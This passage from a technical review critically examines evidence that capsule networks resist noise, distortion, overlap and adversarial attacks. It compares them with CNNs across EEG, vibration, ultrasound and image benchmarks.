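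The capsule network's average lead over EEGNet depends heavily on one person, for whom it was 11.6 percentage points better. Without that person, the average lead falls from 2.1 points to 0.9. EEGNet did better for four of the nine people. The differences vary so much that the average lead is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Ha and Jeong also tuned the capsule network much more than the CNNs. They tried many combinations of layer sizes, routing passes and reconstruction settings, which gave accuracies from 69.15% to 78.44%, and reported the highest as their result. Reporting the same score that was used to choose the design tends to exaggerate its accuracy.

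The best version used a single routing pass, so agreement between capsules could not have produced the result. Three passes gave 78.30%. Training the network to reconstruct its input mattered more, adding about 1.7 points. The CNNs reached almost 100% accuracy on the training data, compared with 79% for the capsule network, so less overfitting is a more likely explanation than better filtering of artifacts.

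Ha and Jeong trained on each person's first three recording sessions and tested on the last two. This split suits a device that someone calibrates once and uses again later. But they added no artifacts, so the experiment measured accuracy on naturally variable signals.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores in *Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures in EEG Signals via Micro-Capsule Networks*. Their small capsule network distinguished seizures from healthy brain activity with 99.94% accuracy, and was 99.06% accurate when activity between seizures was added as a third class. For comparison, they quote accuracies of 99.38% and 96.73% for a CNN from another group's paper.

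The data came from five healthy people and five patients, and a filter had already removed interference such as muscle activity. Wang and colleagues cut 500 recordings into 11,500 one-second windows, shuffled them and put 70% in the training set. They don't describe any step to keep windows from the same recording in the same set. Each recording gave 23 windows, so with a random split, about 15 of the other 22 windows from a typical test window's recording would be in the training set. The network could then score well by recognising the recording or the patient, and might do much worse on a new patient.

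In the comparison between healthy people and seizures, a classifier could also learn to tell the measurement methods apart, because the healthy recordings came from electrodes on the scalp and the seizure recordings from electrodes inside the skull. The comparisons between seizures and other recordings from inside the skull don't have this problem, and accuracy there was still 99.49% and 99.62%, but they do have the same problem with shuffled windows.

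It is also unclear what routing contributed. Wang and colleagues set the number of "routing iterations" to 400, which appears to be a number of training cycles, and they didn't test the network without routing.

### Machine vibrations

Engineers look for damaged bearings by measuring vibrations, and several groups have tested capsule networks on these signals with added white noise. White noise changes each measurement independently, so it is easier to average out than the vibration of a neighbouring machine. Researchers usually give its strength relative to the signal in decibels. At 0 dB the signal and noise have equal power, at −3 dB the noise has twice the signal's power, and at −20 dB it has 100 times as much.

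*Ensemble Capsule Network with an Attention Mechanism for the Fault Diagnosis* (2022) reports the most extreme result. Its system splits each vibration signal into components, feeds seven of them to separate capsule networks and combines the outputs. At −20 dB, it classified every test sample correctly. Accuracy fell to 81.7% without the attention module, which gives more weight to useful features before they reach the capsules.

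Most of the improvement came from splitting the signal into components before it reached any capsule. A single capsule network with the attention module was 64.9% to 82% accurate on raw vibrations from five datasets, and 100% accurate on the first component alone.

*The Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Bearings* (2024) reports about 96% accuracy at −3 dB for a capsule network trained with noise. Training without noise lowered accuracy by only one or two points, which is encouraging, but the noise test did not include a CNN. The samples were windows cut from random positions in the recordings and then divided at random, so training and test samples could overlap.

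*Fault Diagnosis of Bearings with Small Sample Size Using Improved Capsule Network* (2024) reports 94.6% at −3 dB and credits the capsules and dynamic routing for the noise resistance. But the network also has two attention modules, and a separate step converts the signals into images.

Networks without capsules can also cope with heavy noise. One in *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Bearings Using Denoising Multi-Channel Mixture of CNN* (2025) got 91.8% right at −6 dB, where the noise has four times the signal's power. The data came from the same public collection, but the set-up was different, so this figure doesn't show which approach is better. In the same experiment, ResNet18, a common CNN, got only 50% right. A capsule network could therefore look excellent or unremarkable at that noise level, depending on which network it was compared with.

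### Ultrasound and other medical images

Beamforming combines the signals from an ultrasound probe's many small sensors into an image. The simplest method, delay-and-sum, corrects for the different arrival times and adds the signals with fixed weights. A slower method, MVDR, calculates new weights from the data to suppress interference.

Rahoof, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *CapsBeam*, trained a capsule network to produce images like those from MVDR with less computation. They then trained it further on images that combined five scanning angles. They tested it on simulations and on phantoms, which are objects with known contents that stand in for tissue:

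| Method | Contrast, simulation (dB) | Contrast, phantom (dB) | Sideways blur, simulation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-and-sum | 13.78 | 11.70 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-CNN | 13.45 | 11.30 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-VBF | 14.89 | 12.20 | 0.45 |
| CapsBeam | 17.36 | 15.48 | 0.47 |
| MVDR | 21.66 | 15.09 | 0.45 |

CapsBeam had better contrast than the other two small networks and reduced visible clutter in images of a carotid artery and a breast mass. This clutter is a structured disturbance from real measurements, so the result is more relevant to artifacts than a test with white noise would be.

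The contrast-to-noise ratio compares the contrast between two regions with the variation in brightness inside them, much of which is speckle. By this measure, CapsBeam did better than delay-and-sum on the phantom (1.84 against 1.04) but worse on the simulation (2.0 against 2.37).

CapsBeam also learned from target images in which another method had already reduced the interference. Its success shows that a capsule network can learn to imitate that method, but does not show that agreement between capsules rejects artifacts absent from its training data. Rahoof and colleagues did not test a version without routing, and their system forms images rather than classifying them.

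Dynamic routing may not be the best choice for classifying medical images either. *ParseCaps* (2024) compared routing rules in a basic CapsNet and got 98.35% accuracy with dynamic routing and 99.01% with an attention-based rule, but it measured only accuracy and speed. In their review, Khoulqi and El Ouazzani note that capsule networks are not yet widely used in clinics and list a lack of regulatory validation among the obstacles.

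### Fruit in uncontrolled photographs

The fruit-recognition system in *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* deals with clutter rather than sensor noise. Its hardest dataset has 10,639 photographs from the web, showing 19 classes of fruit whole, sliced, bagged or still on the plant, often with other fruit in view. The capsule network classified 98.28% of images correctly, compared with 95.61% for DenseNet-201, the best of ten CNNs. Its lead on three easier datasets was less than one percentage point.

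A standard CapsNet scored 96.72%, 1.1 points above DenseNet-201. Spacing out the convolutional filters so that each covered a wider area added another 1.1 points, and an automated search for good settings added 0.5, bringing the lead to 2.7 points. All these versions used the same number of routing passes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of routing from that of the rest of CapsNet.

The paper describes the automated search only for the capsule network, and some of the CNNs seem to have been poorly trained. On a dataset of supermarket produce, ResNet-50 reached 49.86% accuracy, while the deeper but very similar ResNet-101 reached 90.85%. Such a large gap is hard to explain by depth alone, so a lead of two or three points over the CNNs is weak evidence for capsules.

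## Do capsule networks cope better with distorted or overlapping shapes, and which component is responsible?

CapsNet's reputation for robustness comes largely from two 2017 experiments in which it beat a CNN, one on distorted digits and the other on overlapping digits. Other researchers later built simple CNNs that beat CapsNet on both tests. The researchers also found that dynamic routing lowers accuracy on distorted digits but probably raises it on overlapping ones.

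### The two results from 2017

In the first experiment, Sabour and colleagues trained CapsNet and a CNN on MNIST digits placed at random on a black 40 × 40 pixel background. They tested both networks on affNIST, a dataset of MNIST digits that have been rotated by up to 20 degrees, stretched, sheared and shifted.

To make the comparison fair, Sabour and colleagues stopped training CapsNet early, when its accuracy on undistorted digits (99.23%) was about the same as the CNN's (99.22%). On affNIST, CapsNet classified 79% of digits correctly and the CNN 66%.

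The second experiment used MultiMNIST, where the network has to name both digits in an overlapping pair. CapsNet had an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a CNN with more than twice as many parameters. Sabour and colleagues had looked for a good CNN by widening it step by step until its accuracy stopped improving.

"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" also reported a 7.5% error rate on MultiMNIST for CapsNet with a single routing pass. Selective routing therefore accounted for 2.3 points of CapsNet's 2.9-point lead. The paper reported no such comparison for affNIST, so it gave no evidence about what caused that result.

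### A plain CNN that does better on distorted digits

In a 2021 study, Gu and colleagues listed five things that CapsNet has and an ordinary CNN lacks: the matrices that produce votes, dynamic routing, the squashing function, the margin loss and the reconstruction loss. They also noticed that the 2017 CNN lacked global average pooling, a common layer in modern image classifiers that replaces each filter's map with a single number, the average over all positions. The 2017 CNN instead had fully connected layers, which give every position in the map its own weights.

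Gu and colleagues built a new CNN from CapsNet's two convolutional layers, a global average pooling layer and an output layer. They stopped its training at 99.22% accuracy on undistorted digits, as in the original experiment. Their comparison includes three modified CapsNets from *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (2019), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Gu and Tresp. The versions without routing give every vote the same fixed weight.

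| Network | Parameters (millions) | affNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 CNN | 35.4 | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 | 81.81% |
| CapsNet with one shared matrix per digit | 7.5 | 89.03% |
| The same, without routing | 7.5 | 93.21% |
| CNN with global average pooling | 5.3 | 94.11% |

The 13-point lead from 2017 was therefore over a weak CNN. EM routing's lead on new viewpoints had similarly shrunk when Hahn and colleagues gave all the networks the same convolutional base.

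This doesn't mean CNNs beat every capsule network on affNIST. EM routing reached 93.1% in the same comparison, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' variational Bayes network, which the comparison leaves out, reached 96.9% with early stopping. But the old CNN figure of 66% has stayed in use. In 2024, *ParseCaps* compared its own affNIST accuracy of 84.32% with that figure as evidence of robustness.

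### What each component contributed

Gu and colleagues then took the capsule network with shared matrices and no routing, and changed one component at a time. They trained each network without early stopping and averaged the results of five runs.

| Change | MNIST accuracy | affNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.29% | 93.55% |
| Add dynamic routing | 99.21% | 90.07% |
| Give each child its own matrices | 98.98% | 80.49% |
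| Remove the squashing function | 97.93% | 80.42% |
| Remove the reconstruction loss | 99.39% | 93.49% |
| Redraw the image from all ten digit capsules | 99.43% | 95.09% |
| Replace the margin loss with cross-entropy | 99.27% | 94.67% |

Adding dynamic routing increased the number of errors on affNIST by about half. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which is more than twice the variation between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

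Gu and Tresp think the coupling coefficients polarize during training, moving towards 0 or 1, and that this makes the network overfit to the viewpoints it has seen. They take the claim of polarization from another group's work, though, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zhao and colleagues at Ford that most coefficients in trained networks were still at 0.1.

Removing the squashing function lowered accuracy even more, but this probably has little to do with distortion, since accuracy also fell on undistorted digits and even on the training images. The margin loss requires each capsule's length to be near 0 or 1, which is hard to learn if nothing limits the length.

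### Why a shared matrix amounts to averaging

The biggest improvement to the capsule network came from sharing matrices. In the original CapsNet, every child capsule has its own ten matrices, even if another child detects the same type of part two pixels away. Gu and Tresp point out that each matrix learns only from what appears at its own position in the training images. If rotating a digit puts a slanted stroke at a position where none appeared during training, the resulting vote may be meaningless.

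They therefore gave each digit j one matrix, W(j), for all the children to use. Without routing, every vote has a weight of 0.1, so the parent's total is

s(j) = Σᵢ 0.1 × W(j) × u(i) = 0.1 × W(j) × Σᵢ u(i).

Because every child capsule uses the same matrix, the network would get the same result by adding up the capsules first and applying the matrix once. Adding up a filter's outputs over every position is global average pooling, apart from a constant factor.

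Sharing one matrix among all children also gives up the original idea of a capsule network. In the face example, the mouth and the nose needed different matrices because they sit in different places relative to the face, and this difference made agreement between their votes informative. With a shared matrix, two votes agree whenever the two children have similar outputs, whether or not the parts are arranged correctly. The most accurate capsule network in Gu and Tresp's experiments therefore no longer checks how the parts fit together.

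Even the number of capsule types and the size of each capsule made little difference. In the supplement to their study, Gu and colleagues tried between one and 32 types of child capsule, and between eight and 32 numbers per capsule. Accuracy on affNIST stayed between 92.9% and 94.1%.

Gu and Tresp also offer a mathematical argument that routing is unnecessary. A vote's weight and its matrix always appear multiplied together, so training could build the weight into a new matrix:

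W′(i,j) = c(i,j) × W(i,j).

This argument holds only if c(i,j) is the same for every image. Dynamic routing recalculates c(i,j) for each image, which it must do to discard a part disturbed by an artifact. The argument shows that a network can learn the average effect of routing, but not that it can learn to ignore a stray part in a particular image.

Their experiments are more convincing. Removing routing slightly raised accuracy on all four ordinary datasets they tried, for example from 74.6% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10.

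### The size of the filters

CapsNet and the 2017 CNN also had filters of different sizes, nine pixels wide in CapsNet and five in the CNN. Gu and colleagues varied the width in each network and measured accuracy on affNIST:

| Filter width | CapsNet | 2017 CNN | CNN with average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 65% | 87% |
| 5 | 70% | 66% | 91% |
| 7 | 76% | 67% | 92% |
| 9 | 79% | – | 94% |
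| 11 | 87% | – | 91% |

They conclude that filter size explains CapsNet's lead over the 2017 CNN. The table only partly supports this. When both networks use five-pixel filters, CapsNet's lead shrinks from 13 points to 4, and with three-pixel filters it disappears. But with seven-pixel filters the lead is 9 points, because wider filters help CapsNet a lot and the 2017 CNN hardly at all. Something else in CapsNet must let it benefit from wider filters, and the study does not identify what.

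Wide filters might help because they let a single child capsule cover most of a digit, which leaves little for later layers to assemble. With nine-pixel filters, each child capsule covers a patch 17 pixels wide, and an MNIST digit fits in a box 20 pixels wide. If this explanation is right, affNIST is not a very demanding test of whether a network can combine parts into wholes.

Average pooling also doesn't fully explain the new CNN's success, since it deals with shifts. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added average pooling to the CNN VGG-16 and tested it on shifted ImageNet photographs. The average accuracy loss fell from 9 points to 5. They note that average pooling has no built-in ability to handle rotation or scaling.

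Some of the tolerance to rotation probably comes from the training digits, because people write at different slants. Sabour and colleagues gave this as the reason for CapsNet's moderate robustness to small transformations, and it would apply to a CNN as well. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, 2026) generalizes max-pooling beyond shifts to affine transformations and derives limits on how much each pooled value can change when the image is distorted.

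### A small reproduction from 2026

*Hinton Problems* (2026), a catalogue by cybertronai, repeats 53 experiments from Hinton's papers in code that runs on a laptop. In its version of the distorted-digit experiment, the *affNIST robustness test*, CapsNet got 85.5% right and a CNN got 87.5%.

The experiment was much simpler than the original. The CapsNet had 288 child capsules of four numbers each and no decoder. Both networks trained on only 5,000 images. The affNIST website was down, so the programmers made their own test set of 2,000 digits with fairly mild distortions.

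The networks were also not matched for accuracy on undistorted digits, where CapsNet scored 90.4% and the CNN 92.9%. The distortions lowered CapsNet's accuracy by 4.9 points and the CNN's by 5.4. Stronger distortions lowered CapsNet's accuracy by 17.5 points and the CNN's by 17.0. These are single runs, so they suggest that the two networks were about equally robust, not that the CNN was more robust.

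According to the page, a bigger CapsNet, the real affNIST images or a decoder might each be enough to put CapsNet ahead. A decoder seems unlikely to be enough, because removing the reconstruction loss changed affNIST accuracy by less than 0.1 points in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

### Traffic signs and photographs

Handwritten digits are an easy case, and capsules might be more useful on images with more complicated structure. In *RobCaps*, Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) tested this on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 by shifting the test images by 10% to 25% of their size, rotating them by up to 20 degrees and zooming in or out by up to 20%.

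Their main capsule network was DeepCaps, a deeper design in which some layers slide the same weights over all the capsules, as a CNN does with its filters. They compared it with ResNet20, a 20-layer CNN:

| Transformed images | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (affNIST) | 87.60% | 96.39% |
| Traffic signs | 81.14% | 89.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.66% | 75.84% |

Elsewhere the paper gives DeepCaps 84.14% on the traffic signs, which would still leave it well behind.

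Marchisio and colleagues conclude that capsules preserve spatial relationships, and that this matters more as images become more complex. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on a 2.8-point lead on one dataset. They do not report how much accuracy varied between runs, and they did not match the networks' accuracy on untransformed images.

They also built a plain CNN as deep as DeepCaps, and it did much worse on all three transformed datasets. They take this as confirmation that capsules help. But this CNN ended in a fully connected layer, while ResNet20 uses average pooling, so the comparison may have the same flaw as the one from 2017.

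Their test of routing isolates its effect better, because they changed only the number of passes in DeepCaps. Cutting the passes from three to one raised accuracy from 87.60% to 87.72% on affNIST, from 84.14% to 84.54% on the traffic signs and from 78.66% to 79.86% on CIFAR-10. The differences are small, but dynamic routing clearly wasn't the reason for DeepCaps's lead on CIFAR-10. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the learned matrices link some features to the wrong class, and that routing strengthens these links along with the correct ones.

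### Building rotation into the filters

A convolutional layer already handles shifts in an orderly way: if the image shifts, the layer's output shifts with it. The technical term for this property is equivariance. In symbols,

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where T transforms the image x and T′ is the corresponding transformation of the output. Group-equivariant convolutions extend the property to other transformations. For quarter turns, for example, the layer applies every filter in four orientations.

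Venkataraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma (2022), in *RobustCaps*, put capsule layers on top of seven blocks of these convolutions. They also used a different routing rule, which compares the votes for a parent with one another. Each vote's score is the sum of its cosine similarities to all the votes for that parent, including itself. A softmax over the children then turns the scores into weights.

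This rule avoids two weaknesses of dynamic routing. Because the children compete with each other, an outlying vote can lose its influence without going to another parent. A vote's length also has no effect on its weight. In the earlier example, where an artifact's vote was three times as long as the others, dynamic routing left parent A tilted by 65 degrees. The new rule would give the artifact 16% of the weight and tilt A by 29 degrees. RobustCaps also rescales the votes beforehand so that long ones don't dominate the sum.

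Venkataraman and colleagues tested the network on images that they had rotated by any angle and shifted by up to two pixels:

| Network | Rotated CIFAR-10 | Rotated CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 59.90% | – |
| ResNet-34 | 81.65% | 52.11% |
| Best equivariant ResNet | 89.41% | 65.92% |
| RobustCaps | 91.36% | 67.18% |

A capsule network beat strong CNNs on color photographs here, which is rare in this literature. But all the networks had also trained on rotated images, so the test measured how well they learned from rotations, not how well they handled unfamiliar ones.

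Most of the benefit came from the equivariant convolutional filters. Switching to them raised ResNet-18's accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 by 10.5 points, and RobustCaps scored only 2 points higher than that. When Venkataraman and colleagues replaced the blocks below the capsules with a simple convolutional network, accuracy fell to 74.95%. They did not test RobustCaps without its routing rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

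### Overlapping digits, where routing seems to help

For MultiMNIST, Gu and colleagues started from the full CapsNet and again changed one component at a time. They trained these networks on 6 million pairs of overlapping digits.

| Change | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% | 93.26% |
| Remove dynamic routing | 90.28% | 90.07% |
| Share one matrix per digit | 86.92% | 86.44% |
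| Remove the squashing function | 87.71% | 87.24% |
| Remove the reconstruction loss | 90.28% | 90.17% |
| Replace the margin loss with cross-entropy | 91.64% | 91.19% |

Every component of CapsNet helped on this test. Routing removed 32% of the errors, close to the 31% it removed in the 2017 experiment, where the error rate fell from 7.5% to 5.2%.

Gu and Tresp found no benefit from routing, with 95.49% accuracy without it and 95% with it. However, the 95% figure may come from the 2017 paper rather than a new run, as their dynamic-routing result for affNIST does. Routing did better in both comparisons that clearly used the same set-up with and without it.

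Sharing matrices was the best change for distorted digits and the worst for overlapping ones. Averaging over all positions mixes the strokes of both digits and discards where each stroke was.

Gu and colleagues think that routing helps by giving the network more capacity to fit complicated patterns. Accuracy rose as much on the training pairs as on the test pairs, which is consistent with their explanation but also with routing helping by sorting the strokes into two digits.

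Sabour and colleagues had reported signs of such sorting. In an image of an 8 and a 1, the loop of the 8 did not activate the capsule for 0, because the 8 already accounted for it. Competition between parent capsules can produce this effect, known as explaining away.

Suppose one child capsule detects the lower loop of an 8 and votes for both 8 and 0, while another detects the upper loop and votes only for 8. Each vote has length 1, and the two votes for 8 point in the same direction. If 8 and 0 are the only parents, their lengths are 0.50 and 0.20 after the first pass. The lower loop's vote for 8 has the stronger agreement because 8 is longer, so routing shifts that child's output away from 0. After the third pass, 8 has a length of 0.67 and 0 has a length of just under 0.10.

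Gu and colleagues also tested a CNN with fully connected layers and filters as wide as CapsNet's. It still did better on MultiMNIST, with 97.11% accuracy against CapsNet's 95.18%. Its fully connected layers retain information about where each feature is, which the CNN with average pooling cannot do. In the supplement, they repeated the test with a much smaller training set of ten pairs per MNIST digit. The fully connected CNN did better at every filter size, reaching 85.2% with nine-pixel filters against CapsNet's 80.2%.

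Each test therefore needed a different CNN, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single CNN beat CapsNet on every test. Cybertronai's *MultiMNIST + CapsNet (Dynamic Routing Between Capsules)* trained a much smaller CapsNet on 6,000 pairs of digits. This CapsNet named both digits correctly in 48.6% of pairs, but there was no CNN to compare it with.

### How close is overlap to an artifact?

Of these tests, overlapping digits are the most similar to an artifact lying over an object. The second digit covers the same area as the first and has its own structure, as an eye blink does in a brain recording, whereas rotating or stretching a digit adds no other object to the image. The votes from the second digit also agree with each other, as votes from an artifact may.

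In MultiMNIST, however, the second digit has its own parent capsule, to which routing can assign its strokes, and CapsNet trains on millions of labelled pairs. An artifact usually has no parent capsule of its own, so the MultiMNIST result gives much less reason to expect routing to help with an artifact that was absent from the training data. The two tests that drew zigzag lines across MNIST digits gave conflicting results.

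Attention, to which Sabour and colleagues compared routing, has done better in a related test. Gu (2022), in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to weight each patch. They were more robust than CNNs when natural corruption damaged some of the patches, because attention could give the damaged ones little weight, but they were more vulnerable than CNNs when an attacker designed the damage.

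## Do capsule networks resist changes chosen to fool them?

Capsule networks keep more of their accuracy than similar CNNs under many standard attacks, but much of that lead disappears when researchers design the attack specifically for capsule networks. Their decoders can also flag suspicious images. This check works well on simple digits and badly on color photographs if the attacker knows about it.

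### Why an attack is a different test from noise

Random noise changes an image in a random direction, whereas an attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Suppose an image consists of d numbers and lies at a distance r from a flat boundary between two classes. An attacker who knows the shortest path to the boundary needs a change of length r. A random change of length L moves the image only about L/√d towards or away from the boundary, so it has to be about r√d long to reach it. That is about 28 times as long as the attacker's change for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 numbers.

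*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) notes that this square-root rule also holds for more general classifiers. But Fawzi (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary is curved, the exact ratio depends on the curvature. One network can therefore be more robust than another to noise but less robust to attack. So the good results Roy and colleagues reported under noise do not show how their capsule network would fare under attack.

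The result of an attack test also depends on the attacker's skill. If the attack fails, either no small harmful change exists or the attacker did not find one.

### The 2018 claim

Hinton and colleagues attacked their EM routing network and their CNN on smallNORB. The attack used the gradient to find whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changed every pixel by the same amount in that direction. As the changes grew, the CNN's accuracy soon fell well below the 20% expected from guessing among five classes, while the capsule network's never did. The capsule network also did much better than the CNN when the attack took several smaller steps.

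These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network. Hinton and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, making the altered images with one CNN and then giving them to the capsule network and a different CNN. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the other CNN, so its advantage appeared only when the attack used its own gradients.

### How unhelpful gradients can hide a weakness

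A gradient attack fails if the gradient is unusable, for example because its values are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Hinton and colleagues checked for this and found that their capsule network's gradient had fewer zeros than the CNN's, though its values were about 100 times smaller. In a known case of false robustness, the gradient values were smaller by a factor of 10¹⁶. A factor of 100 should not affect an attack that uses only the sign of each value.

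But a gradient of ordinary size can still point the wrong way. Suppose the network's error depends on one number x as follows:

error = x + 0.1 × sin(100x).

Raising x by 1 always increases the error by 0.8 to 1.2. But the small ripples make the slope negative at about 47% of points, where an attacker who follows it will move in the wrong direction. Counting zeros would not reveal this problem. Routing could plausibly make gradients less useful in this way because it passes each vote through several rounds of exponentials and divisions.

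### Four attacks on matched networks

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, compared capsule networks using dynamic routing with CNNs of almost equal accuracy. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of color photographs of house numbers. None of their four attacks limits the size of the change, so they measured how large a change each attack needed. Larger numbers mean a more robust network. Each cell gives the CNN first and the capsule network second:

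| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.40 / 1.82 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| Boundary | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 1.38 / 0.72 |
| DeepFool | 1.07 / 2.02 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Universal | 6.71 / 11.45 | 2.61 / 5.31 | 2.46 / 8.59 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that produces a particular wrong answer. The boundary attack uses only the network's answers, not its gradients. DeepFool accepts any wrong answer and approximates the network as linear near the image. The universal attack searches for one change that fools the network on many images, and stops when accuracy falls below 50%.

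The capsule network needed a larger change than the CNN to be fooled in nine of the 16 comparisons, so Michels and colleagues' conclusion that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily" as CNNs is a little too simple. However, seven of those nine comparisons used DeepFool or the universal attack, and both attacks appear to have worked badly on capsules.

Forcing a particular wrong answer, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, should require larger changes than getting any wrong answer, as DeepFool does. The Carlini-Wagner attack did need larger changes on the CNN for all four datasets, but on the capsule network it needed smaller ones for every dataset except CIFAR-10. DeepFool had evidently missed smaller changes that would have worked. The universal attack evidently missed some too, because changes that Michels and colleagues computed on the CNN also fooled the capsule network, although they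 were smaller than those computed on the capsule network itself.

The other two attacks are a better guide to robustness. Under both, the capsule network was more robust on MNIST, no better on Fashion-MNIST and worse on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### Leaving routing out of the attack

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, tested the suspicion about routing more directly. They compared ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN, with a capsule network that used dynamic routing on top of the same convolutional layers. On clean images, both were about 92% to 93% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 94% on SVHN.

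A standard attack calculates gradients through the whole network, including routing. Their "vote attack" instead targets the plain average of the votes, so routing plays no part in finding the change. The complete network, with routing, then classifies the altered image. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Data and attack | ResNet18 | Capsules, standard attack | Capsules, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
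| CIFAR-10, one step | 16.6% | 44.6% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, many steps | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| SVHN, one step | 14.6% | 58.3% | 49.2% |
| SVHN, many steps | 0.1% | 34.8% | 8.1% |

The vote attack, which ignores part of the network, did more damage than the standard attack in every row, so the standard attack had not found the most harmful changes. Much of the capsule network's apparent robustness therefore came from the difficulty of attacking through the routing step. The capsule network still led by about five to eight points under the many-step attack. Gu and colleagues declined to credit this lead to capsules, because their capsule network had more parameters and a stronger attack might reduce its accuracy further.

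The lead nearly vanished with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. ResNet18 then kept 43.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on SVHN. The capsule network, trained on both kinds of attack, kept 44.1% and 34.9% under the vote attack.

Gu and colleagues also examined how a standard attack changed the votes. Most votes for the correct class ended up almost at right angles to that class's capsule, so they contributed little to it. The votes for the strongest wrong class became longer, and routing strengthened them further by giving them larger coupling coefficients, much as it favored the long artifact vote in the two-parent example.

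### Deeper capsule networks

Marchisio and colleagues reported results more favorable to capsule networks in the adversarial experiments in *RobCaps*, which again compared DeepCaps with ResNet20. Under a many-step gradient attack with a limit on the size of the change, DeepCaps kept 50.4% accuracy on traffic signs, against 19.0% for ResNet20, and 37.5% on CIFAR-10, against 1.4%. On MNIST, however, ResNet20 kept 86.8% accuracy and DeepCaps only 1.2%.

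Marchisio and colleagues conclude, as they did for distorted images, that capsules help more as images become more complex. Michels and colleagues' two better attacks suggest the opposite, since capsules did better only on MNIST. The two studies used different networks and different attacks, and Marchisio and colleagues did not use an attack that avoids routing. In their most convincing test, they attacked each network with images made using the other, and DeepCaps again did better than ResNet20 on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. This is their best evidence because DeepCaps' own gradients could not have protected it from images made with ResNet20.

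The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the ranking on MNIST. It fooled ResNet20 every time but DeepCaps only 86.8% of the time, and it needed larger changes to fool DeepCaps. However, Marchisio and colleagues stopped the attack after ten steps on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. The attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so a failure after ten steps may only mean that the search was unfinished.

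They also attacked the single-pass version of DeepCaps. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, it was harder to fool than the version with three passes:

| Data | Fooled, three passes | Fooled, one pass | Change needed, three passes | Change needed, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.8% | 74.0% | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 98.8% | 84.1% | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0.34 | 0.46 |

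Self-routing, which has no agreement step, had a lower fooling rate than either on all three datasets. Under the other attack, three passes were slightly better than one on MNIST. The paper reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell faster without dynamic routing, which would mean routing helped, but it concludes that routing didn't help. Adversarial training had a clearer effect, increasing the size of the change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.34 to 0.84.

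An earlier paper by Marchisio and other colleagues, *CapsAttacks* (2019), found that a nine-layer VGG network was slightly less vulnerable to attacks than a capsule network. Even so, *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) credits capsule networks with "inherent robustness" to attacks and cites *RobCaps* among its evidence.

Most reported tests of newer designs use standard gradient attacks, which can overstate a capsule network's robustness. *OrthCaps* (2024), which removes redundant capsules, reports 9% higher accuracy than CapsNet under one such attack on CIFAR-10. The large version of *MSPCaps* stayed accurate under two such attacks, but the small version became less accurate than the original CapsNet once the changes exceeded 0.01 on the attack's scale.

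### Checking the answer by redrawing the image

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, proposed detecting attacks instead of resisting them. If an attacker alters a 4 so slightly that it still looks like one but the network calls it a 3, the decoder's drawing from the capsule for 3 should look unlike the input. The system flags the image if

distance(input, drawing) > θ,

where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Qin and colleagues set θ as they did for corrupted digits, with 5% false alarms. They then counted the attacks that both changed the answer and escaped the check, first with a standard many-step attack and then with one that also tried to keep the drawing close to the input:

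| Data and attack | CapsNet | CNN, drawing from predicted class | CNN, drawing from whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, aware of the check | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, aware of the check | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| SVHN, standard | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN, aware of the check | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

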